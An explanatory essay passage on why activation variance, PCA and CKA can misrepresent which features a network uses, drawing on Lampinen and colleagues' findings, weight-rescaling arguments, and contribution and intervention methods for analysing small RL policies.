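Rescaling shows that a unit's variance needn't reflect its importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that ordinary training produces the same mismatch between variance and importance for whole features. They trained small networks to answer two independent questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was what value one entry had, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new lists.

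For each feature, the researchers measured how much of the last hidden layer's variance a linear regression on the feature's value could explain. *Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, reports over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one, even though the output layer made a yes-or-no decision for both.

A PCA plot of the layer showed two clearly separated clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only the first two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components.

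Lampinen and colleagues then confirmed that the network used both features. Adding or subtracting a vector for one feature reversed every answer to the question about that feature. It didn't affect answers about the other feature unless the vector was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller vector, as we would expect from its smaller variance.

Part of the imbalance came from learning order, since training the network on the hard question first narrowed the gap. The network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. But with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature, and some image classifiers favoured shape even though they had learned colour sooner.

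Comparisons between networks can be misleading too. Representational similarity analysis, like CKA, compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. By this measure, two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders may also neglect weak features, because training rewards them for reconstructing the variance.

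These networks weren't policies, and their tasks were artificial, but a policy could plausibly have the same imbalance. If progress through a level accounts for most of a layer's variance and the coin's position for a few per cent, a plot of the layer would suggest that the agent ignores the coin, whether or not it does.

### Does training keep the weights balanced?

One reply to the rescaling argument is that training would never produce a factor of 100. There is some mathematics behind this. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the network's outputs, so it doesn't change a loss L that depends only on them. The derivative of L with respect to c must therefore be zero at c = 1:

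w·∂L/∂w + b ∂L/∂b − u·∂L/∂u = 0

Gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at a rate equal to minus its gradient, which gives

d/dt (‖w‖² + b² − ‖u‖²) = −2(w·∂L/∂w + b ∂L/∂b − u·∂L/∂u) = 0

The difference between the squared sizes of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights therefore doesn't change during training. For h1 it is 2 − 1 = 1 in the original policy and about 20,000 in the rescaled one, so training that starts from small weights wouldn't reach the rescaled version. Weight decay also works against the rescaled version, because it shrinks the difference towards zero.

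The rule is exact only for plain gradient descent with tiny steps. Langosco and colleagues, like many others, used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Still, there is evidence that scores in trained agents aren't arbitrary. Resetting low-scoring units improved the performance of Sokar and colleagues' Atari agents, while resetting random units ruined it. If low scores had come mostly from harmless rescaling, resetting low-scoring units should have been similarly damaging.

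In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give broader reasons to expect regularity. They argue that a theory of training is emerging that predicts aggregate statistics of networks, and describe how starting weights and regularisation steer training towards particular solutions. They also expect such a theory to break down in many small, handcrafted cases. The two-unit policy is certainly one of those, so it proves that such a case is possible but not that it is typical.

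The scale of a unit also affects later training. In the rescaled policy, a gradient step on h1's outgoing weight changes the score for pushing right 10,000 times as much as it did before the rescaling, because the gradient and the activation that the weight multiplies are both 100 times larger. A unit's activity can therefore provide information about future learning even when it provides none about current behaviour.

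This reply shows that extreme rescaling is unlikely, but not that a unit's mean measures its importance. Lampinen and colleagues' networks were trained in the ordinary way and were still lopsided. The reply also doesn't apply to the swapped policy, because its weights are exactly as balanced as the original's.

### What normalising can fix

Another reply is to use measures that don't depend on scale. If we divide each column of H by its own standard deviation before computing a rank, a PCA plot or CKA, the factor c cancels out. The number of zeros doesn't depend on c. A researcher can also rescale every unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal size, which makes the original and rescaled policies identical, and then compute the statistics.

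Dividing by the standard deviation removes the freedom to rescale single units, but it also gives a unit that varies slightly at random the same weight as one that drives every action. Lampinen and colleagues similarly object to ignoring variance because much of what a layer contains is noise. In their two-question network, at most two directions in the last hidden layer could affect the output. They add that cosine similarity, which depends less directly on variance, gave similarly biased results.

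Other freedoms also remain after normalising. If we split h1 into nine copies and divide its outgoing weight among them, nine of the layer's ten columns respond to the right, however we scale them. Normalising also uses only the activations, so it can't distinguish the four policies with the same hidden layer, or two policies whose activations match on every recorded state.

### Adding the weights and interventions

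The strongest reply is to stop using activations alone. In the last hidden layer, we can multiply a unit's activation by its outgoing weights to get its contribution to each action score. For h1, the averages over the four states are:

| Policy | Contribution to "push right" | Contribution to "push left" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0 |
| h1 rescaled by 100 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 0 |
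| Output weights swapped | 0 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

Each unit in the last hidden layer contributes its activation times its output weight to each output. Scaling up a unit's activation and scaling down its output weights to compensate leaves these contributions unchanged, while swapping output weights between units visibly changes them. Contributions from earlier layers pass through further nonlinearities, so researchers need ablation or patching to measure their effects. Zero ablation and mean ablation have the same effect before and after rescaling, but fixing a unit at a chosen number does not, because an activation of 10 is average for the rescaled h1 and enormous for the original.

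Interventions can also miss features and mechanisms that matter. As Lampinen and colleagues point out in their follow-up, researchers usually use regression, PCA or clustering to choose what to change, so they tend to test the features that account for the most variance. A successful test shows that a feature matters, but not that researchers have found every feature that does. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute, making one mechanism look like the only one.

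If two policies differ only on states outside the recording, researchers can in principle distinguish them by their weights. The incoming weights of h1 are (1, 1) in the original policy and (3, 0) in the angle-only one, so only the original uses the velocity. Nobody can read a network as large as the maze agent's this way, since it has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Researchers have to think of competing explanations first, then run the network on states where those explanations predict different actions. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing behaviour as completely as possible across many deliberately varied settings, though they accept that this may be hard for systems with richer inputs and outputs.
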